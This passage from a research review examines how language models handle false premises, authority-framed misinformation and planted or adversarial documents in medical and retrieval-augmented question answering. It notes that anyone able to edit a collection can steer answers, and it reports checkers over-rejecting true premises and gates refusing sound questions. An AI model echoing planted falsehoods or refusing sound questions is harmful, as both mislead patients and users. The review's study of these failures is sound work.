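Some of the prompts were also debatable. For example, all eight models failed to correct a statement that the Sistine Chapel is in Rome. The chapel is in Vatican City, a separate state inside Rome, but many people would not correct the statement either.

Models are swayed far less by false claims that appear to come from a patient than by those that appear to come from an authority. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, false statements overturned 69.5% of correct answers when attributed to a guideline or other official document, 65.2% when no source was stated, and only 18.5% when presented as a patient's own belief. Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same pattern with the bare assertion. It raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points when it appeared to come from an authority, but by only 4 when it appeared to come from a patient.

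A larger study by Omar and colleagues had similar findings. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts and concluded that how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the same study, adds that appeals to authority made models more likely to accept a false claim, while most other kinds of faulty argument made them less likely to.

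It is often sensible to discount a patient's opinion about a diagnosis and to rely on a guideline more than a stranger's remark. But the models can only go by the wording, so they treat a false sentence in the style of a discharge note as being as reliable as a real one. This is a particular risk for specialist systems, whose inputs are largely official-looking text.

The models also discounted what patients believed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they simply defer to the user. But the patients in those questions are characters in exam cases, while the person demanding an article is the user. Someone asking a chatbot about their own health is both patient and user, and these studies don't show whether the model would be more likely to discount their beliefs or defer to them.

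More reasoning before the answer helps only somewhat. In the tests by Sathyanathan and colleagues, it raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points but also made the responses more decisive, including the wrong ones. In 43% of the 240 failures the researchers examined from two open models, the models selected supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. The models often expressed uncertainty at first, then made a small error while assembling support for the claim and built the rest of the argument on that error. On the medical questions from Zhou and colleagues, more reasoning slightly reduced the share of correct answers that GPT-5.4 lost, from 39.6% to 36.1%, but raised it for a small Gemini model from 37.5% to 54.0%.

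Linzmayer and Elhadad studied when the false sentence takes effect. They took 40 reasoning traces in which the small DeepSeek model had reached the wrong option without mentioning the sentence that suggested it. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the false sentence, and had the model finish the answer 30 times. If the model still chose the wrong option, the false sentence must already have influenced the reasoning before the cut.

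The wrong option became the more likely result about a third of the way through the reasoning when the question included a false medical claim, and about 70% of the way through when it included a bare assertion. The false claim seems to change how the model interprets the case, while the assertion seems to affect mainly the final choice. However, the researchers did not compare these results with reasoning from unaltered questions, so the delay may be partly because models normally settle on an answer late.

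## How misleading questions and documents affect retrieval

A false premise in a question can distort a model's answer, and in a retrieval system it can also distort the search that chooses the passages.

### The path of a false premise

The misleading question "What is the best ibuprofen dose for a patient on warfarin, since it does not affect bleeding?" ends with a false clause, which a keyword search can't detect. The search gives almost no weight to "not" because the word appears in nearly every document, so a passage containing "ibuprofen affects bleeding" scores about the same as one containing "ibuprofen does not affect bleeding". Embeddings capture more of the meaning, but a sentence and its negation still tend to have similar vectors. The false clause may even help retrieval here, because it adds "bleeding" to a question otherwise about doses.

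Retrieval can also do harm when a question has a false premise, because it may return text that matches the premise instead of text that can be used to test it. *FVA-RAG* (2025) calls this "premise-confirming retrieval bias". For the warfarin question, the closest matches might include the dosing directions on an ibuprofen label and the reassuring sentence about clotting times in the prescription label.

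If the search also finds the guidance that contradicts the premise, the model's input contains the dosing directions, the NHS advice and the Scottish passage on bleeding. Nothing in the input marks the conflict between the Scottish passage and the question. The user has asked for a dose and one passage gives one, so the most direct answer quotes that passage and cites it accurately. To do better, the model has to identify the assumption in the question and connect it with the passage that contradicts it.

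Suppose the search misses the guidance and instead returns the dosing directions and a piece of the prescription label that ends with the reassuring sentence. No passage contradicts the premise, and one appears to support it. The model would have to work out that a normal clotting time doesn't rule out bleeding, and that none of the passages confirms what the user believes. It has probably learned about this well-known interaction in training and could correct the user from that knowledge. But the prompt usually tells the model to answer from the passages, to guard against invented facts, and here that instruction discourages the correction.

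### False premises with and without retrieval

Few studies from 2026 put the same misleading questions to a model with and without retrieval. The clearest comparison covers general knowledge rather than a professional field. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia sentences and the web pages those sentences cite. In 200 of the questions, a program changed a detail such as a surname, date, country or quantity. One of these asks which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of *Sinoeocrinus lui*, and the correct response is that the premise is false. The prompt encouraged the models to reply "I don't know" or "False premise question" where appropriate. Each model answered once without retrieval and once with five retrieved documents.

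| Model | False premises caught, no retrieval | False premises caught, with retrieval | Sound single-fact questions answered correctly, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 50.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 35.0% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.5% | 14.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.0% | 1.5% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 5.0% | 75.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 31.0% | 20.5% | 73.5% |
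| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 22.8% | 78.5% |

On questions with false premises, retrieval more than doubled GPT-5's score but lowered the scores of four other models. The high scores of Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 without retrieval mean little, because both models tended to label any question as having a false premise. GPT-4.1 mini's results are more informative. Retrieval raised its score on single-fact questions with true premises from 11.1% to 80.6%, but when the premise was false, the model went from making few corrections to making almost none. If a document matches everything in the question except one date, it still contains a name, and the model answers with that name. That answer was presumably marked wrong, although it might have helped a user who had only mistyped the date.

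The false details had little effect on the search. With three of the four search methods, ranking scores for false-premise questions were within 1.3 points of those for sound single-fact questions. The fourth method, which supplied the documents for the main test, scored about five points lower on the false-premise questions. But changing one detail leaves most of a question's wording intact, and a premise that misdescribes the whole subject could make the search much less accurate.

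Do and colleagues also separated the cases in which the search found all the right documents from those in which it didn't, roughly as in the two versions of the warfarin example. The contradicting document helped GPT-5, the strongest model, somewhat. Among the premises it had missed without retrieval, GPT-5 caught 46.3% when the search found all the right documents and 36.5% when it didn't. The figures for the weaker GPT-4.1 mini were 0% and 1.6%, so the document didn't help it.

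The closest recent result in medicine is the test by Zhou and colleagues, in which a search tool greatly reduced the damage from a false sentence added to an exam question. Gemini 3.1 Pro could run its own searches in that test, whereas the models here received five documents from a single search. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) provides a larger set of 3,610 altered questions for testing retrieval systems. Some have false premises and others have sincere mistakes or irrelevant sentences, but they are also about general knowledge.

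### Rewording, typing errors and extra detail

A question can make retrieval less accurate without containing anything false. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) changed questions in five ways that were meant to keep their meaning. GPT-4o rewrote each question to be more formal, to include redundant information, or to be more ambiguous, and a program inserted typing errors into 10% or 25% of the words. For a question about when the Cannes film festival takes place, the redundant version explained at length what the festival is, and the ambiguous version asked when it "might" be held.

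The researchers made five versions of each question for every type of change. They combined four search setups with three small language models and tested the twelve resulting systems on two sets of general questions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with answers in PubMed. The table gives recall at 5, the share of relevant documents that the search placed in its top five.

| Wording of the question | BioASQ, keyword search (BM25) | BioASQ, embeddings (BGE) | General questions, embeddings (BGE) |
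|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.2% | 36.1% | 64.6% |
| More formal | 37.9% | 34.8% | 61.7% |
| More ambiguous | 33.4% | 30.2% | 51.6% |
| Redundant information | 25.0% | 33.0% | 55.1% |
| Typing errors in 10% of words | 35.9% | 30.4% | 50.0% |
| Typing errors in 25% of words | 29.9% | 27.8% | 34.4% |

Perçin and colleagues found that keyword search outperformed embeddings on the original biomedical questions, but adding redundant information to the questions cut its recall by almost half and left it well behind embeddings. Each extra word in a question can raise the rank of an irrelevant passage that contains it. A false clause also adds words, as does the patient history a nurse might type before asking about ibuprofen. False clauses may therefore reduce recall too, but this is an extrapolation from harmless additions, since the study did not test false clauses.

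To find out whether the problems came from the search or from the answering, they also tested the language models alone, both without documents and with only the correct documents. They then calculated the correlation between the change in the whole system's results and the change in each part's results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two changed together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

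On one of the general sets, with BGE and Llama 3.1 8B, the losses correlated more strongly with the search results (0.27 to 0.40) than with the model's own results (at most 0.16). On BioASQ, the pattern depended on how the question was changed. Losses from typing errors correlated mainly with the search results (0.21 and 0.23). Losses from redundant information correlated more strongly with the model's results with correct documents (0.35, against 0.05 for the search), as did losses from ambiguity (0.33 against 0.15). Even with the right biomedical papers in the prompt, redundant information in the question made a correct answer less likely.

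All these correlations are weak. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The split also depends on the search method. With BM25 and the same Llama model, losses from redundancy correlated more with the search than with the answer. The scoring program only checked whether the output contained the expected answer text, so it would have marked down correct answers worded differently. The models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and current ones would probably handle clutter better.

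### When the documents are false as well

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) varied the documents and the wording of the question together. They used health questions from two rounds of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The 2020 round covered treatments for COVID-19, and the 2021 round covered general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Assessors had judged real web documents for each question as helpful (correct and credible) or harmful (contradicting the medical consensus). The researchers kept the 22 COVID-19 questions and 27 general ones that had at least one document of each kind. These questions had 422 helpful and 296 harmful documents in total.

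They added six sets of adversarial documents from earlier research, which a language model had written to promote the wrong answer. Six models then answered each question without a document and with each document separately. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer took the established position. A second model's judgments agreed closely with Gemini's (kappas of 0.90 and 0.82), but no humans checked the judgments. For neutrally worded questions, the table gives the share of answers that took the established position.

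| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful, from the web | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Adversarial, one of the mildest sets | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Adversarial, the most damaging set | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

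GPT-4.1 could answer nearly nine in ten general health questions correctly on its own, but almost none when given a single document from the most damaging set. The other four models did no better with such a document, scoring between 0.4% and 2.2%. Ordinary harmful web pages did more damage than some of the adversarial documents, so a collection can mislead a model badly even if no one has tampered with it.

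The models did better on COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained them more to resist pandemic misinformation than other false claims, such as those about toothpaste and pimples. That is plausible, but the COVID-19 documents came from news sites and the others from the general web, which may explain some of the difference.

Each question also came in two loaded versions. For a treatment that works, the wording consistent with the facts was "My doctor told me that Dupixent can treat eczema", followed by a request for more information, and the inconsistent wording expressed disbelief. For a treatment that doesn't work, the researchers swapped the two. These are GPT-4.1's results on general health:

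| Document supplied | Wording consistent with the facts | Neutral | Wording inconsistent with the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| Helpful | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| Harmful, from the web | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

Without a document, GPT-4.1 scored about 22 points lower when the question contained a false presupposition than when it was neutral. A helpful document narrowed the gap to about 5 points. This is the study's best evidence for grounding, because a correct source largely offset the user's mistaken belief. A harmful document lowered the score, and the false presupposition then lowered it slightly further.

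Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that models always did best with consistent wording and worst with inconsistent wording, but their tables contain exceptions. With helpful documents on COVID-19, GPT-5's answers matched the established position 86.0% of the time when the wording was consistent and 95.8% when it was inconsistent. Claude 3.5 Haiku also did best with inconsistent wording when it received harmful COVID-19 documents. The results without documents are based on only 22 or 27 questions, so a difference of a few points there is not meaningful. In general, the document affected the answers far more than the wording did.

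The next tests, on GPT-4.1 alone, mixed good and bad evidence. On general health with consistent wording, a document from the most damaging set left only 1.7% of answers correct. Adding one helpful document raised that to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second. One good source therefore prevented many of the errors, but more than half of the answers were still wrong. On COVID-19, another damaging set gave 55% alone and 68% or 77% with a helpful document. (The study's text assigns these COVID-19 figures to the neutral wording, but its table lists the 55% under the consistent one.)

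Results were clearer with larger pools of ten passages. When eight passages were helpful and two adversarial, GPT-4.1 took the established position in nearly all answers, and often in every one. When the proportions were reversed, using the most damaging set, it scored 4.35% on general health questions with consistent wording and 0% with inconsistent wording. These percentages fit totals of about 23 general questions and 16 on COVID-19, so one question can change a result by four to six percentage points.

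Finally, the researchers mixed all the documents together and had a standard reranker choose ten passages. More than nine in ten of the chosen passages were adversarial, and with neutral wording GPT-4.1's score fell to 13.0% on general health and 24.9% on COVID-19. This is a warning about ranking by similarity, but the mixture was extreme, with six adversarial documents for every helpful one and over three-quarters of the collection adversarial before reranking. The reranker also didn't use the loaded wording to choose passages, so the study measures how a false premise affects the answer but not how it affects the search.

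### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

The documents that misled GPT-4.1 contradicted answers that it usually gave correctly from its weights. Researchers call this context-memory conflict. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes it as a gap between two probabilities:

p(answer | question), from the model's training alone

p(answer | question, passage), after it has read the passage

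In ordinary retrieval, the model generates its answer with the retrieved passage in context and never computes the answer it would give without the passage. A passage can therefore override a correct learned answer without any step that compares the two.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often this happens. They wrote 1,294 questions with short factual answers, including 249 on drug doses from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. They recorded each model's answer without documents, then supplied the source document with its key fact either intact or altered. The altered doses, for example, ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

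When the document was wrong and GPT-4o's own answer had been right, GPT-4o adopted the document's error 60.8% of the time and kept its own answer 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus adopted the error 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer had been wrong, both models switched to the correct answer about 90% of the time.

One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It corrected its answer to 30 mg when the document gave that dose, and went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. But when the document gave 45 mg, a smaller error that a busy reader would also be likely to miss, it answered 45 mg.

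Across the test, models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from their own. They also followed the document less when they were more confident in their learned answer. For every 10 extra percentage points of probability a model gave that answer, it was between 1 and 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject. GPT-4 followed documents less when the prompt invited it to use reasonable judgment than when the prompt required strict adherence. In a separate run, adding four similar documents reduced the rate at which GPT-4o adopted errors from 58.2% to 38.3%.

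Other early experiments seemed to give conflicting results on whether models follow a passage or their training when the two disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the conflict in results to the quality and amount of evidence. In a 2021 study that only swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their learned answer 47% of the time. In a later study that used fluent text written to support the false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. The 2026 paper also cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could answer from training fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible false passage.

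The model's learned answer can also be uncertain because its training data conflicts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes this kind of conflict, which is likely for facts that change over time or are disputed, from context-memory conflict. For example, if a guideline revised a dose halfway through the training period, the model would have a weaker learned answer to weigh against the passage.

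The newest evidence, *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026), suggests that recent models still follow plausible false documents. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 advanced questions in health, psychology and economics, chosen because every model answered them correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a convincing document supporting one wrong option.

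In multiple-choice tests, the models mostly chose the document's answer, but they usually rejected the openly absurd claims in an older test set. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their learned answers most often. Only about a third of all responses mentioned any conflict with the document. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanation shown to the user, so some users would have received the false answer without the warning the model had generated.

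Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models themselves, rather than experts, rated the plausibility. In a few cases, models also reported a conflict in documents written from the correct answer, either by mistake or because the generated text contained errors.

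### The cost of trusting documents

A model that follows its documents can correct its own errors, but it will also repeat errors in the documents. On the drug questions in ClashEval, GPT-4o was right 57.8% of the time without a document and 86.3% with a correct one, which is a strong reason to follow documents. Across all subjects, it kept a correct answer against a false document about a third of the time. If that rate holds for the drug questions, its accuracy with false documents would be about 19%, and roughly two in five documents would have to be wrong before retrieval lowered its overall accuracy. Few medical collections are that inaccurate. Even if retrieval raises average accuracy, though, a patient could still get the wrong dose because of a false document, and the citation would make that dose look checked.

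Making a model more sceptical of documents can also make it reject correct ones. Wu and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4o's answer with the one it had learned in training whenever the learned answer ranked higher on a measure of confidence. This cut the errors it took from documents by about two-thirds and raised its overall accuracy, but it also roughly quadrupled the cases in which it kept a wrong answer despite a correct document. In medicine, such a model could keep to an old guideline after the operator has added the new one.

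Reputable sources disagree, so the operator can't avoid the problem by choosing them. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five models answer patients' questions about 1,476 Australian medicines, using PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025. They compared answers based on the abstracts most similar to the question with answers based on the abstracts that most contradicted one another. The contradictory abstracts lowered the answers' word overlap with the official patient leaflets. The paper's text gives an average drop of 18.2%, but the scores in its table give about 12%.

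Contradiction probably caused only part of that fall. Choosing the abstracts that contradicted one another *least* also lowered word overlap, by about 9%, which suggests that most of the loss came from giving the models less relevant abstracts. Word overlap is also a poor test of whether medical advice is right. Med-LLaMA3, the one medical model, lost about as much as a general model from OpenAI, so its medical training did not visibly reduce the loss.

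Deliberate tampering exploits the same reliance on documents. Anyone who can add to or edit the collection may be able to change a system's answers without changing the model. Systems that search the open web are the most exposed, and those that use a small collection with controlled access are the least exposed. Results from Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the damage depends heavily on how many of the passages the model receives are false. Tampering is also hard to detect afterwards, because an answer that repeats a false passage will pass any check against the retrieved text.

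## Declining, correcting the question and checking the answer

A system can respond well to a misleading question by declining, by correcting the premise, or by answering only the part that its evidence supports. Developers have tried to encourage these responses with training and with checks at several stages. These methods can all make a system reject sound questions too, so a fair test has to include both sound and misleading questions.

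### Choosing between the three responses

Correcting the question is appropriate when the evidence contradicts its premise. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 physician-checked questions with such false premises. In one, a relative has heard that nobody will treat a 70-year-old woman's lymphoma because it is advanced, and asks what to expect. If the model declines to answer, the family goes on believing that she can't be treated. A good response explains that advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable, and tells them to see a doctor. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model tested, fully corrected 27.2% of the false premises, and GPT-4o fully corrected 5.8%. These models are old, and the rates are low partly because nearly all the questions were chosen after at least one model had failed them.

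Declining is appropriate when there is no evidence for an answer, but the model has to describe the gap accurately. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested this by letting models search a March 2025 copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft and asking about items added later, such as copper horse armour. One model correctly responded that the passages listed only other kinds of armour. Another replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item", so it would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because an old corpus can't show that something doesn't exist now. A legal model could make the same mistake about a statute passed after its documents were collected.

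This also matters for planted details such as "serum neurostatin", the invented blood test. A model that flatly said the test doesn't exist would be right, but the same habit would lead it to wrongly deny that new tests exist.

A partial answer is appropriate when the evidence supports only part of a full one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines questions where a model should answer some parts and abstain on the rest. *CLADE* (2026) examines cases where the passages narrow the answer without settling it. For example, if the passages identify a patient's painkiller only as an NSAID, the model can warn about bleeding with warfarin but can't give a figure for the risk.

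Some systems don't separate these cases. A self-evaluation prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) lists false premises, ambiguity and unsolvable problems together as reasons to abstain. A model given that prompt should decline the lymphoma question.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and abstaining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

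p − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores 0. If the system has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c). The system should therefore answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right if a wrong answer loses 1 point. The threshold rises to 75% if a wrong answer loses 3 points, and to 90% if it loses 9.

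*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating this rule in test instructions. The prompt gives a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, which is the same rule rearranged. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Many tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which sets the penalty c to zero, so a guess can never lower a model's score.

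In an invented example, a test has 100 questions, 20 of them unanswerable. A cautious system declines 40, gets 57 right and gets 3 wrong. Another system answers all 100, getting 74 right and 26 wrong.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Cautious system (57 − 3c) | Eager system (74 − 26c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55.5 | 61 |
| 1 | 54 | 48 |
| 3 | 48 | −4 |

On the 40 questions that only the eager system answers, it gets 17 right and 23 wrong. The two systems therefore score the same when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 17/23, or about 0.74. The cautious system scores better when the penalty is higher.

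The rule doesn't penalize refusals, but a nurse who gets no answer may guess or lose time looking elsewhere. If the cautious system's three errors were all on answerable questions, it declined 20 answerable questions. Deducting half a point for each of those refusals raises the break-even penalty for a wrong answer from 0.74 to about 1.17.

Someone also has to choose c, and the choice can decide which system scores higher. In *CAR-RAG*, Petrova, Koriakov and State tested retrieval methods on 706 questions about car repair. They set penalties so that one contradicted claim cancels 2.5 supported ones, and one unverifiable claim cancels one. Their method reduced contradicted claims from 8.4% to 6.4% compared with ordinary embedding search, but raised unverifiable ones from 13.6% to 19.8%. Applying their penalties to these rates gives ordinary search the higher score, 43.4 against 38.0. With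 the other penalty unchanged, their method would score higher only if a contradicted claim cancelled more than 5.2 supported ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether to give a model credit for a correct answer from its own memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) includes 18 questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the corpus, and penalises any attempt to answer them, even a correct one. The reasoning is that a system that answers from memory here will also do so when its memory is wrong. The penalty makes sense for questions about a hospital's private protocols, where a general answer may not match local rules. It makes less sense when a nurse asks about a warfarin interaction, if the model answers such questions reliably and the search missed the relevant page.

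### Checking whether the passages are enough

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains the information needed for a definitive answer. Checking for sufficiency requires only the question and the passages, so the check can run before the model answers. Given one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

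Declining whenever such a check fails would lose many correct answers, though it is the simplest way to use the check. When the passages were insufficient, the strongest models Joren and colleagues tested were still right 35% to 62% of the time. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the model already knew the missing fact, or it took one step of the reasoning from the passages and the rest from its training.

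Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. A small statistical model turned the two signals into a score, and the system declined to answer when the score fell below a threshold that the operator could set. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, this raised the share of answered questions that were right by up to 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the threshold. It made no improvement in one of the six comparisons.

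A simpler option is to tell the model to decline when the passages lack the answer. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* on 12 small and medium-sized models, with 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient sets of passages. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Models that answered fewer insufficient cases often refused more sufficient ones. Phi-4 answered the fewest insufficient cases, 40.0%, but refused 18.3% of the sufficient ones. Zephyr 7B refused only 3.0% of the sufficient cases, but answered 82.7% of the insufficient ones.

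Their alternative, RINSE, is a separate checker that adds up three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, the second measures whether any passage contains a likely answer, and the third comes from a small language model's internal response to all the passages together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient set of passages, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time (chance is 50%). It takes about 37 milliseconds per question. A recent OpenAI model using Joren and colleagues' prompt scored 78.4%, but it could only answer yes or no, so it often tied, and each tie counted as half correct.

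Chen and colleagues then used RINSE to decide whether to call the 12 models. On average, the share of cases answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often evidence is insufficient and how heavily wrong answers are penalized. For simplicity, assume that every answer from sufficient passages is right and every other answer is wrong, with one point for a right answer and none for declining. If half the questions lack evidence, the gate raises the total score when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.6 points. If only a fifth lack evidence, the penalty must exceed about 2.5 points.

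A system can also respond to a failed check by searching again. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) lists the missing facts to guide the next search. But further searching can make models less likely to report that information is missing. In Thakur and colleagues' test of 27 models, a single search raised the share of unanswerable questions on which models reported that information was missing from 17.1% to 56.4%. Allowing up to two more searches lowered it to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. One model correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched further, found a passage on Magma Cubes and used that instead.

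Joren and colleagues seem to have found that a single search had the opposite effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question when given no passages, but only 18.6% when given them. But all their questions had answers, so retrieval should have reduced refusals to some extent. Thakur and colleagues counted refusals only on questions without an answer in the corpus.

A sufficiency check is also poorly suited to misleading documents. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, a passage containing a wrong answer can be sufficient, because the check is made without the correct answer. Instructions to abstain have a similar weakness. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compares small models given good, degraded, missing and misleading evidence for the same questions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* reports that an explicit instruction to abstain worked well in that study when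 evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. The evidence filter that Kim and colleagues trained for medical questions also judges support, so it might keep a false passage that appears to provide it.

### Checking the premise

For the misleading question about the best ibuprofen dose for someone on warfarin, a sufficiency check might approve a drug label because it gives a dose, without testing the question's false claim about bleeding. Joren and colleagues left false-premise questions out of their tests. A premise check extracts the question's assumptions and looks for evidence on those first.

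In *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model rewrites each question as a relation between named things. A question about whether *The Return of the King* was nominated for the best director Oscar becomes Nominated(*The Return of the King*, Academy Award for Best Director). The system searches a knowledge graph, which is a database of such relations, for the closest match. If the match conflicts with the question, the system adds the sentence "This question contains a false premise" before the model answers. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, this took about 0.6 seconds, not counting the search.

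With the best search method, the check caught 94.4% of false premises about films and other art, with a reported false-alarm rate of 0.95%. But judging from the percentages in the results, the test had about 90 questions with a false premise and only 15 without one, too few to establish such a low rate. On two more balanced sets of general claims, the better configurations caught 93% to 94% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 9% to 16% of the true ones.

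The check raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the art questions from 83.8% to 92.4%, but a general warning that the question might contain a false premise did just as well. For Qwen2.5, the same warning lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 86.7%, while the check raised it to 95.2%. A general warning, like the one-line warning that Omar and colleagues tested on planted details, does not indicate which questions the model should doubt.

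Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) make the best case against premise checks in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They gave models premises already extracted from questions and asked whether each was true. One set of premises came from *Cancer-Myth* and the other from synthetic questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database.

| Checker and evidence | False cancer premises rejected | True cancer premises accepted | False Wikidata premises rejected | True Wikidata premises accepted |
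|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 93.0% | 32.8% | 92.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, web search | 96.0% | 31.0% | 93.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, four passages | 94.0% | 42.2% | 95.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, four passages | 97.0% | 12.9% | 96.7% | 32.0% |

The checkers reject nearly all false premises, but they also reject many true ones, apparently because they treat a premise they can't prove as false. A test containing only false premises would miss this problem and make them look excellent. A clinical model built on Llama 3 did no better, accepting at most 32.8% of the true cancer premises. With extra reasoning, Gemini accepted fewer true cancer premises in every setting.

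How much this matters depends on how often people ask questions with false premises. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13%. At that rate, answering directly without checking premises scored best overall on all four of their benchmarks. The estimate is rough, and they note that the rate may be higher in medicine and law, where laypeople know less.

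The most favourable figures in the table are those for Gemini with web search on Wikidata premises. If 100 questions each had one premise and 13 of those premises were false, a check with these figures would catch about 12 of the false premises but also reject about 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be wrong. With the cancer figures, it would reject about 60 of the true premises.

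A mistaken correction also does more harm than a needless refusal, because it gives the user false information. If it is penalized as heavily as any other wrong answer, raising c doesn't make the check worthwhile as long as mistaken corrections outnumber good ones. It would be safer to correct a premise only when a passage contradicts it, and to describe it as unconfirmed when the search finds nothing either way.

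### Scoring whether a question is in scope and answerable

A controller is a program around the model that decides which step comes next. Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami (2025), in *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval*, built one for photonics, the engineering of devices that use light. A small model first checks whether the question belongs to the field, and the controller stops if it doesn't. Another model then scores how well the system could answer, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. If the score is below 0.75, the controller splits the question into parts and runs searches on the weak ones, up to five times. If that fails, the user sees a message that the system couldn't reach high confidence.

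On 60 questions, the controlled system's answers matched the meaning of the reference answer 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a plain GPT model. They contradicted the reference 3% of the time, compared with 20% for the plain model. The controlled system's average answer took 54.6 seconds instead of 16.4 and cost about three times as much, though still under two cents.

With the confidence threshold at 0.5, the system would answer 71.7% of the questions and abstain on 28.3%. The researchers wrote all 60 questions for the field, so the abstention rate is close to a refusal rate on sound questions. The reported percentages imply 51 matching answers out of 60 overall and 38 out of the 43 above the threshold, which leaves 13 among the 17 questions the system would decline. If a matching answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and the other four answers count as wrong, declining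 these questions raises the score only if a wrong answer loses more than 3.25 points.

The threshold poorly separates good answers from bad ones because the model's confidence is unreliable. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.325 on a scale of 0 to 1. Adjusting the confidence scores against known results halved this gap. The decision rule depends on a realistic estimate of p, so an operator should make this adjustment using questions from the system's own field before choosing a threshold.

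### Training a model to decline

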